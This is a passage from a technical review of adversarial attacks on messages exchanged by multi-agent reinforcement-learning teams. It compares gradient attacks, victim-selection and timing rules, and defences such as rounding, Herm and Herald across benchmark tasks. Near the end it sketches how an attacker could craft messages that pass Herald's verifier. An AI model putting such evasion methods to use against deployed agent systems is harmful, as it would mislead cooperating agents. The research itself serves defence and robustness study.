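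The ratio's formula may explain why it is high at such harmless moments. Rewards in Traffic Junction are never positive, so accurate action values are not positive either. If the best action is worth −0.5 and the worst −1.1, the ratio is 5. If the worst action would instead cause a crash and is worth −10, the ratio is only 0.06. An attacker following this rule would attack in the first case but not in the second.

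The skew rule gives every moment the same score, because a car has only two actions, stop and go, and the mean of two numbers is also their median.

The attack timed by the best-to-worst gap did nearly as much harm as the gradient attacks, although the timing idea dates from 2017 and the attack used random messages and the untargeted loss. Recognising when a wrong move causes a crash evidently matters more here than the other refinements.

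### Why the untargeted loss failed in the large junction

In the large junction, the gradient attacks did much more damage with some losses than with others. At the middle rate, with messages ranked by gradient, the reward was −31.7 under the untargeted loss and −210.6 under the weighted loss, compared with −28.2 without an attack. The table shows the rewards at this rate for each loss, with randomly chosen and ranked messages. In every case, the teams shared their observations and the attacker chose the victim and moment by gradient size.

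| Task | No attack | Untargeted, random / ranked | Maximum, random / ranked | Weighted, random / ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.49 / 1.42 | 1.40 / 1.39 | 1.49 / 1.46 |
| Predator Prey, no diagonal moves | 42.4 | 34.5 / 34.2 | 37.8 / 34.6 | 38.3 / 35.7 |
| Predator Prey, diagonal moves | 35.6 | 31.1 / 30.6 | 26.8 / 24.0 | 24.4 / 21.7 |
| Small junction | −1.33 | −6.97 / −7.48 | −7.52 / −9.82 | −7.85 / −8.77 |
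| Large junction | −28.2 | −31.0 / −31.7 | −227.7 / −218.4 | −219.6 / −210.6 |

The obvious explanation is that the weighted loss pushes cars towards worse actions. But a car has only two actions, so making the better one less likely is the same as making the worse one more likely. Let $g$ be the gap in value between them, and $p = 1/(1+e^g)$ the probability of the worse action. The gradients are then

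$$\nabla L_{\text{untargeted}} = -p\,\nabla g, \qquad \nabla L_{\max} = \nabla L_w = -(1-p)\,\nabla g$$

Both point in the same direction and differ only in size, which the attacker uses to choose the victim and the moment. For example, two moments may be equally sensitive to messages, but one is harmless, with a gap of 0.1, while the other has a gap of 5 because a wrong move causes a crash. The untargeted loss scores the harmless moment about 70 times as high as the dangerous one, whereas the other two losses score the dangerous moment nearly twice as high as the harmless one. The untargeted loss therefore leads the attacker to cars for which stopping or going makes little difference.

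The baselines support this explanation. With the untargeted loss and randomly chosen messages, choosing the victim and moment by gradient size gave a reward of −31.0 at the middle rate, while choosing them by the best-to-worst gap gave −188.7. At the highest rate, the gap rule was the most damaging attack, with a reward of −261.1, while the attacks with the maximum and weighted losses weakened to −177.6 and −190.4.

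With only two actions, the maximum and weighted losses should also give identical results. But their rewards with ranked messages were −152.2 and −169.8 at the lowest rate in the large junction. Something other than the formula, perhaps chance or unequal attack rates within the bin, can evidently shift the result by almost 18 points, which is more than the differences between random and ranked messages in that junction.

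### Where ranking messages and aiming for bad actions helped

Predator Prey gives a clearer test of the losses because the predators have more than two actions. When they can move diagonally, many moves lead to much the same place, and aiming for a bad action did more harm than the untargeted loss. The weighted loss with ranked messages did the most harm at every rate. Without diagonal moves, the untargeted loss did about as much harm as the others. This may be because predators with fewer moves have fewer harmless alternatives, so almost any change of action hurts the team.

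Ranking messages by gradient helped the attack most in the diagonal version, where it lowered the reward by a further 2.7 or 2.8 points at the middle attack rate under the two new losses. Standen and colleagues report that ranking did at least as much harm as random selection in 29 of 30 scenarios, where a scenario is one combination of environment, message type and attack rate. The 29 include ties, where the difference was not statistically significant.

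Standen and colleagues report in their conference summary that their attacks had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, where they improved on the baselines by an average of 42%. That average excludes the scenarios where their attacks did not come first, so it overstates the gain an attacker should expect against a new team. Different baselines did best in some of those scenarios.

### Choosing victims in other kinds of attack

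Research on attacks on messages has not addressed how to choose the victim. Standen and colleagues say the same of attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning in general, but *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier methods for choosing which agents in a small team to attack. One method groups agents by their features and ranks them by their contribution to the reward, and another uses an evolutionary algorithm.

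Li, Mao and colleagues look for the set of agents whose failure would hurt a large team most. The attacker chooses the set at the start of an episode and takes over those agents' actions, wholly or in part. There are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000, too many to test one by one, so the method estimates the worst-case damage from recordings of normal play and adds agents to the set one at a time. It beat the baselines in 17 of 18 tasks. Unlike a ranking of separate messages, it can account for agents whose failures do harm only in combination.

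Chen and colleagues' attack on observations chooses a victim at every step, as Standen and colleagues' attacks do, but it learns which agent to choose from the team's losses. In a StarCraft battle with eight allied units, the team's reward was 20 without an attack. It fell to 14.56 when the attacker always misled the same agent, to 12.36 when an evolutionary algorithm chose the victims without regard to the current situation, and to 9.57 when the attacker chose a victim at each step. The three methods also choose the harmful action differently, so the choice of victim may not explain the whole difference.

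A well-chosen victim can also make an attack harder to notice. Chen and colleagues measured the F1 score of a detector that looks for unlikely actions. This score combines the share of attacks the detector found with the share of its alarms that were right. In the same battle, the detector scored 0.86 against random changes to every agent and 0.59 against their own attack.

### RIAL's resistance

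The teams that used RIAL were much harder to harm. In the small junction, gradient attacks with the maximum and weighted losses changed at most 6% of the attacked actions, and no attack pushed the reward below −2.25, compared with −1.85 without an attack. In the large junction, the lowest reward was −32.8, compared with −25.8 without an attack. Only the navigation team's reward fell sharply, from 0.68 to −0.01 under the best-to-worst gap at the highest rate.

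Short messages may explain part of this resistance. A RIAL agent chooses among four symbols, so a teammate's message can carry at most two bits, and a well-trained receiver may rely mainly on its own observation. In the large junction, the RIAL team did slightly better without an attack than the team that shared full observations. Replacing RIAL's symbols with random ones would show how much the receivers depend on them. If that also did little harm, the team's robustness would come from needing its messages less rather than from the messages being hard to corrupt.

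### Attacks that helped the team

Attacks sometimes raised the reward of RIAL teams, as well as that of the navigation team that shared its observations. The largest gain for a RIAL team also came in navigation, where an attack timed by the spread rule raised the reward from 0.68 to 1.38 at the lowest rate. The average number of agents that reached the goal rose from 1.85 to 2.43 out of three. At the highest rate, the same rule cut the reward to 0.03.

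The navigation reward magnifies such changes. With $n$ agents in the team and $n_{\text{goal}}$ of them at the goal, the reward at each step is

$$R = 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{goal}}^2 + n_{\text{goal}} - n}{n}$$

For three agents, this gives a team reward of −0.05 per step when none is at the goal, about −0.02 when one is, 0.05 when two are and 0.15 when all three are. A false message that happens to send the last agent to the goal therefore triples the team's reward for every remaining step.

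Standen and colleagues suspect that training did not teach the teams to play as well as they could. If so, an attack could push an agent out of a poor habit and into a better action. They acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption that the agents are well trained and estimate the value of their actions accurately.

The assumption matters because the maximum and weighted losses, like all the timing rules, use the victim's own estimates. If a badly trained agent gives a good action the lowest value, the maximum loss steers the agent towards that action. A better-trained team would therefore be a fairer test of these attacks, and it might lose more reward to them.

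The experiment also tested only agents without defences, channels without noise or delays, and two kinds of message. Standen and colleagues note that the observations were small, and suggest that attacks might work less well on larger ones because a change of length 1 would be smaller relative to the message. The earlier geometry gives a reason to doubt this, because the worst-case effect on a linear receiver depends on the length of the change and the norm of the weights, not on the length of the message.

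### Rounding to the nearest valid message

Standen and colleagues suggest a defence for any discrete messages, not only RIAL's, in which the receiver rounds an invalid message to the nearest valid one. Rounding undoes every change shorter than half the distance between the two closest valid messages. For RIAL, half that distance is 1, which is also the attack limit, so rounding would have undone almost all the attacks on RIAL in this experiment.

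The protection depends on how far apart the messages are. If a designer spaced 16 symbols instead of four evenly over the same square, neighbours would be only two thirds apart, and an attacker could turn one into another with a change of just over a third. Longer messages can restore the distance. Sending each of RIAL's two numbers three times would put the closest messages about 3.5 apart and protect against any change shorter than 1.7.

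Rounding also works for shared observations that can take only certain values, such as positions on a grid. It would work less well in the diagonal version of Predator Prey, where agents can stand between grid points.

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that rounding pixels to a few values protected networks only on some sets of images, such as handwritten digits. On others, small changes still fooled the network. Most pixels in the digit images are nearly black or nearly white, and these values are far apart, much like RIAL's symbols. In a colour photograph, many pixels lie close to the point where rounding switches from one value to the next, so a small change can push them across. Learned continuous messages could have the same weakness if the receiver simply rounded them.

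Even perfect rounding cannot stop an attacker from replacing one valid message with another. Hu and colleagues' gradient attack on StarCraft teams does this, so rounding would not undo any of its changes.

### Teams that depend on a few channels

The harm from a well-chosen attack also depends on how the team spreads its information. A team of five has 20 one-way channels between agents, but training can leave the team relying on only a few of them. An attacker who finds those few can disable the team with very little effort.

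DMAC, a training method from April 2025 that is unrelated to the similarly named ADMAC, is designed to remove this dependence. It starts with a trained team and trains an adversary to identify and mask the channels that matter most at each moment, so that their messages do not arrive. The team then trains against this adversary. Because the channels it relies on most keep being masked, the team has to find other ways to pass on the same information, and communication spreads more evenly across the team.

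This training, which masks messages, prepares agents more for losing information than for receiving the wrong information that the attacks of Standen and colleagues supply. An agent that has learned to manage without a channel may still act on false messages that arrive through it. Spreading information could weaken an attack on a single victim if the victim can compare several reports of the same fact, but it cannot help when only one teammate has observed that fact.

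## Message designs of 2026 tested against noise and gradients

Researchers tested two designs from autumn 2026 for protecting messages, Herm and Herald, against random faults and gradient attacks. Herm spreads each fact in a message over many numbers. Herald leaves messages unchanged and gives each receiver a module that fills in lost messages and screens those that arrive.

### Storing several facts in one vector

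Song, Yao and colleagues present Herm in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*. Herm builds on hyperdimensional computing, which represents each concept as a long random vector. Multiplying two vectors element by element binds them into a pair, such as "health is low", and adding pairs stores several facts in one vector.

Suppose an agent must report that its health is low and the enemy is to the east. With vectors of eight numbers, each +1 or −1, the message could be as follows:

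| | Numbers |
|---|---|
| HEALTH | +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| LOW | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| DIRECTION | +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| EAST | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1 |
| HEALTH × LOW | +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| DIRECTION × EAST | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Message (sum of the two products) | 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2, 0, 2 |

To find the sender's health, the receiver multiplies the message by HEALTH, which gives 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, −2. It then scores each value it knows against this result by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. LOW scores 8 and EAST scores 0, so the answer is "low". Multiplying the message by DIRECTION instead gives EAST a score of 8 and LOW a score of 0.

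If interference changes the first number from 2 to −2, the right answer to each question still scores 4 and the wrong one −4. Every fact is spread over the whole vector, so one corrupted number cannot erase it.

The other fact cancels exactly in this example. With random vectors, it leaves some interference, which *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) calls crosstalk noise. The receiver removes this noise by picking the closest known vector. Crosstalk shrinks as vectors get longer. According to *HDMark* (2026), the similarity between two random vectors of $D$ numbers is typically about $1/\sqrt D$, and most systems use 1,000 to 10,000 numbers. Herm uses 64 to 256, so its chance similarities are about 0.06 to 0.13, compared with 0.01 for a vector of 10,000.

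As with the weighted-sum receiver earlier, making the message longer reduces the effect of random noise but not of changes chosen by an attacker. If a fact contributes +1 or −1 to each number in the message, random noise of 0.5 per number typically shifts the right answer's score by 3% with 256 numbers and 1.6% with 1,024. An attacker who changes each number by 0.5 can shift the score by 50% at either length.

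Image classifiers that use hyperdimensional vectors tolerate random memory errors well, but *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers* (Yang and Ren, 2020) reports that small, deliberately chosen changes to the images fooled one version in 78% of cases. The attacker saw only the classifier's outputs. However, it altered the images before they were encoded, which in a team would correspond to tampering with a sensor rather than a message.

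### How Herm writes and reads a message

A Herm agent describes each teammate and enemy by attributes such as health and position. It binds each attribute to its value, adds up the pairs, binds the sum to the unit's identity, and adds the results for all units into one vector. A second vector holds the agent's recent actions, each bound to its time step.

Nearby values get similar vectors. For a health of 40%, the agent takes the first 40% of the numbers from the vector for full health and the rest from the vector for zero health. Herm binds vectors with circular convolution, which mixes every number of one vector with every number of the other but serves the same purpose as the multiplication above.

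To choose its actions, the receiver binds each incoming message to its own message, computes a weighted sum, and passes the result through a small trained network. The part of the sum about observations gives more weight to teammates that see different things, and the part about actions gives more weight to teammates that see similar things. None of this requires decoding the messages, which is a separate step mainly for people or language models that read them.

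A receiver could also defend itself by decoding each message and encoding the result again. This would remove any change too small to alter a decoded value, much as rounding does for RIAL's symbols. Herm's messages may be too short for this, since decoding became nearly perfect only at a length of 512 numbers.

### How much noise Herm tolerates

Song and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every message, with a standard deviation between 0 and $2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the average of the messages' largest values. If a message has 256 normally distributed numbers, the largest is about 2.8 times the typical size, so the strongest noise would be more than five times as large as the message.

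An ablation replaced Herm's vector format with a learned neural encoder and kept everything else the same, to measure what the format contributes. The scores below are for a foraging task on two grid sizes.

| Grid | Encoding | No noise | 0.5 φ | 1 φ | 2 φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | Herm | 99.1 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 84.7 |
| 9 × 9 | Neural | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 80.5 |
| 11 × 11 | Herm | 96.1 | 94.1 | 90.8 | 81.8 |
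| 11 × 11 | Neural | 74.3 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 60.3 |

Herm scored higher than the neural version throughout, but much of its lead existed without noise. Moderate noise lowered Herm's score less than the neural version's, while the strongest noise lowered both scores by about 14 points on each grid.

The format made a bigger difference when the receiver decoded it. MAIC is an earlier method whose agents send each other lists of numbers that recommend actions. Under the strongest noise, its success rate in a task called Hallway 4 fell from 100% to 20%. Packing the same lists into symbolic vectors raised the rate to 44.6% with vectors of 256 numbers, 85.5% with 512 and 100% with 1,024. Part of the gain could come from length alone, because sending the original list many times and averaging the copies would also reduce noise, and the test did not include that comparison. In a harder StarCraft task,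 vectors of 1,024 numbers raised the win rate from 16.6% to 34.6% under the strongest noise but lowered it from 78.8% to 70.6% without noise.

### FGSM and PGD against Herm

The gradient attacks also change every message. FGSM moves each number in the message by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 times $\phi$. PGD takes five steps, each a fifth as large as the FGSM step at the same setting, and limits the length of the total change.

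Song and colleagues compared Herm with CroMAC, a method that trains neural messages to be robust, and with a version of MAIC that uses the message ensemble of Sun and colleagues. In Hallway, agents in separate corridors must reach the goal at the same time. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Task | System | No attack | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.3 | FGSM 0.5 | PGD 0.3 | PGD 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
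| StarCraft, 5m_large | Herm | 67.2 | 58.3 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 33.9 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | MAIC with ensemble | 48.9 | 44.1 | 26.5 | 15.1 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | Herm | 79.0 | 68.5 | 35.5 | 25.1 | 63.5 | 58.5 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | MAIC with ensemble | 77.8 | 60.8 | 34.2 | 6.2 | 65.2 | 37.5 |
| Hallway 4 | Herm | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Hallway 4 | CroMAC | 99.3 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 17.3 |

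Attacks barely reduced Herm's performance in Hallway, where a message describes little more than the sender's position. In StarCraft, the largest FGSM attack cut Herm's wins by more than two thirds. The Hallway rows omit MAIC with the ensemble because it succeeded only 5.3% of the time there even without an attack. Ordinary MAIC reached 100%, so the ensemble caused the failure, probably because it discards messages and Hallway agents need all of them.

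These results include a nearly matched comparison of noise and FGSM. In 5z_vs_1ul, noise of 0.5 $\phi$ lowered ordinary MAIC's win rate from 78.8% to 72.4%. An FGSM change of the same typical length lowered the win rate of the version with the ensemble, which was meant to make the team more robust, from 77.8% to 6.2%. Even noise four times as large left ordinary MAIC with a win rate of 16.6%.

PGD did less harm than FGSM at the same setting, but its budget was smaller. Its formula attaches $\phi$ to the projection, which suggests that the length of the whole change cannot exceed $\phi$. FGSM has no such limit, and changing each of 256 numbers by 0.3 $\phi$ gives a length of 4.8 $\phi$. Even the smallest FGSM attack, at 1.6 $\phi$, would be longer than PGD's. PGD still did more damage than this smallest FGSM attack in both StarCraft tasks, so it was probably the stronger method for its length.

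Herm's results also varied more between runs under PGD, and it fell slightly behind MAIC in two of the StarCraft tests. Song and colleagues attribute the variation to Herm's simple structure, in which only a mapping network separates the message from the decision. Gradients therefore pass freely back to the message, and the attacker can clearly see which changes do harm.

This explanation is incomplete, because FGSM uses the same gradients, yet Herm's results varied little under it. MAIC's results also varied more under PGD, although its structure differs from Herm's. Herm's two deficits, each about two points, are within the reported variation.

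The gradient attack is also a more informative test of Herm than of MAIC, because gradients pass freely through Herm. MAIC's ensemble chooses messages at random and takes a vote, which can hide the harmful direction from the attack without removing it. An attacker who planned for the vote might therefore do more harm to MAIC than the table shows.

### Predicting messages that never arrive

In Herm's noise tests, a damaged message still reaches the receiver. In most digital networks an error check would discard it, and Hu and colleagues designed Herald for messages lost this way. They mostly test it on links that lose 90% of messages, where an agent waits ten steps on average to hear from a given teammate.

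Herald attaches to a team that has already learned to play with perfect communication, and leaves the team's networks unchanged. At each receiver, a tracker keeps a running summary of the game. Its inputs are the messages that have arrived, which teammates' messages are missing, and how long each teammate has been silent. For every lost message, a predictor estimates the probability of each possible symbol and outputs a confidence $c$ in that estimate, between 0 and 1.

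The receiver already uses attention to decide how much each message counts. Herald adds $\log c$ to the attention score $a$ of a predicted message, which makes its weight proportional to

$$e^{a + \log c} = c\,e^{a}$$

If one real and one predicted message have equal scores and the prediction's confidence is 0.25, the real message gets 80% of the weight.

To train Herald, Hu and colleagues recorded 240 games with perfect communication, deleted messages at random and taught the module to restore them. They then recorded another 240 games with Herald filling the gaps, so that it also learned from situations its own mistakes had created. Without this second stage, the win rate in one scenario was 5 percentage points lower.

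The table shows win rates over 1,000 games per scenario at 90% loss, except for the first column of results, where nothing was lost.

| StarCraft scenario | No loss | Herald | Last message reused | Lost messages ignored | No messages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 81.8% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 51.6% |
| 2s3z | 80.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 50.6% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 93.0% | 91.6% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 70.9% |
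| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| corridor | 57.9% | 52.5% | 16.5% | 13.5% | 6.1% |

Reusing old messages, the main idea of temporal message control, worked poorly here. At this loss rate, more than half the time a receiver has heard nothing from a given teammate for at least six steps. In 5m_vs_6m, agents that relied on old messages won less often than agents that received no messages.

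Herald also coped with message loss rates it had not trained on, from 60% to 97.5%, and with losses that came in bursts. Earlier teams that trained with message loss did well only at the rate they had trained on.

### Screening messages that do arrive

The predictor does not check whether messages are reliable, so a separate part of Herald, the verifier, computes the trust score. The verifier predicts each message from the tracker's summary and the receiver's current information, then measures how surprising the received symbols are and how uncertain the prediction was.

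The verifier needs both the surprise and the expected surprise because a surprising message is suspicious only if the prediction was confident. Each of the 32 state symbols in a message can take 32 values, and the surprise of a value is the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability. If the verifier assigns one value a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally, any other value has a surprise of 5.7, compared with an expected surprise of 0.7. If it assigns all 32 values equal probability, every value has a surprise of 3.5, which equals the expected surprise, so the message is not suspicious.

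The verifier then compares the message with others from the same step, giving less weight to those it has already rated less trustworthy and capping the influence of each. Herald accepts a message only if its final trust score is at least 0.5.

### Flipped, replayed and gradient-made messages

Hu and colleagues tested the verifier in the corridor scenario, in which six agents fight together. Each link delivered a genuine message 10% of the time. In one test, every link also delivered a manipulated message at a rate between 10% and 90%, so between half and nine-tenths of the messages that arrived were false. In the other test, the attacker hijacked between one and six agents and manipulated 90% of their messages.

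| Manipulation | What the attacker changes | Effect without the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 10, 20 or 30 of the 33 symbols, at random | Second most damaging overall, but sometimes helpful with 10 changes |
| Replayed | Nothing, but the message is 10, 20 or 30 steps old | Least damaging |
| Gradient-made | Up to 10, 20 or 30 symbols, chosen for their effect on the receiver's action | Most damaging |

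With the verifier, the team recovered under all three manipulations, even when the attacker hijacked whole agents, an attack the verifier had not been trained on. The results are plotted as curves, so the size of each loss and recovery is known only roughly.

Ten flips could help the team because the attacker's messages always arrived and were still mostly correct. The following averages are for one link at one step, at a manipulation rate of 90%.

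| Symbols flipped per message | Correct symbols received | False symbols received |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 18 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 27 |

The attacker was in effect repairing a broken link. Extra information helps only if it is better than Herald's own prediction, and with 10 flips it apparently was. The same effect explains why the win rate partly recovered at high attack rates with 20 flips. On a link that lost few messages, flipping 10 symbols would mostly replace good information with bad.

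A message with ten changes chosen using gradients harmed the team, even though it has at least as many correct symbols. The number of false symbols therefore matters less than which symbols are false and what they make the receiver do.

In some of the tests with ten flips, the team did better without the verifier. The verifier learns to tell genuine messages from manipulated ones, so it discards a manipulated one even when most of its content is useful. ADMAC's reliability estimator learns whether a message supports a good action, whoever wrote it. That could be the better goal for flipped messages on a very poor link.

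### Attackers that ignore the verifier

Neither design's protection against random faults extended reliably to changes chosen by an attacker. Herald's predictor restored most of the wins lost to missing messages, but without the verifier the team was still vulnerable to messages made using gradients. Herm withstood both noise and gradient attacks in Hallway, but large FGSM changes to its messages eliminated most of its StarCraft wins.

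The two tests differ in how far the attacker took the defence into account. Herm has no separate filter, and the attacker computes its gradients through the same network that makes the decision, so the attack accounts for the defence. Five-step PGD is still a fairly weak search, and Herm might do worse against one with more steps.

Herald's gradient attacker knows the receiver's incoming messages and the state of its tracker, but it chooses symbols only for their effect on the action and makes no attempt to pass the verifier. The verifier, meanwhile, had trained on the same kind of manipulation that it faced in the test. An adapted attacker would solve a different problem:

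$$\max_{\hat m}\; \text{change in the receiver's action} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{trust score of } \hat m \ge 0.5$$

This attacker would need the verifier's weights or a good copy of them. It would probably concentrate on symbols that the verifier cannot predict confidently, and send its messages after a long silence, when predictions are least certain. Xue and colleagues' message filter lost much of its benefit once they retrained the attacker against it, and Herald's verifier has not been tested against an attacker retrained in this way.
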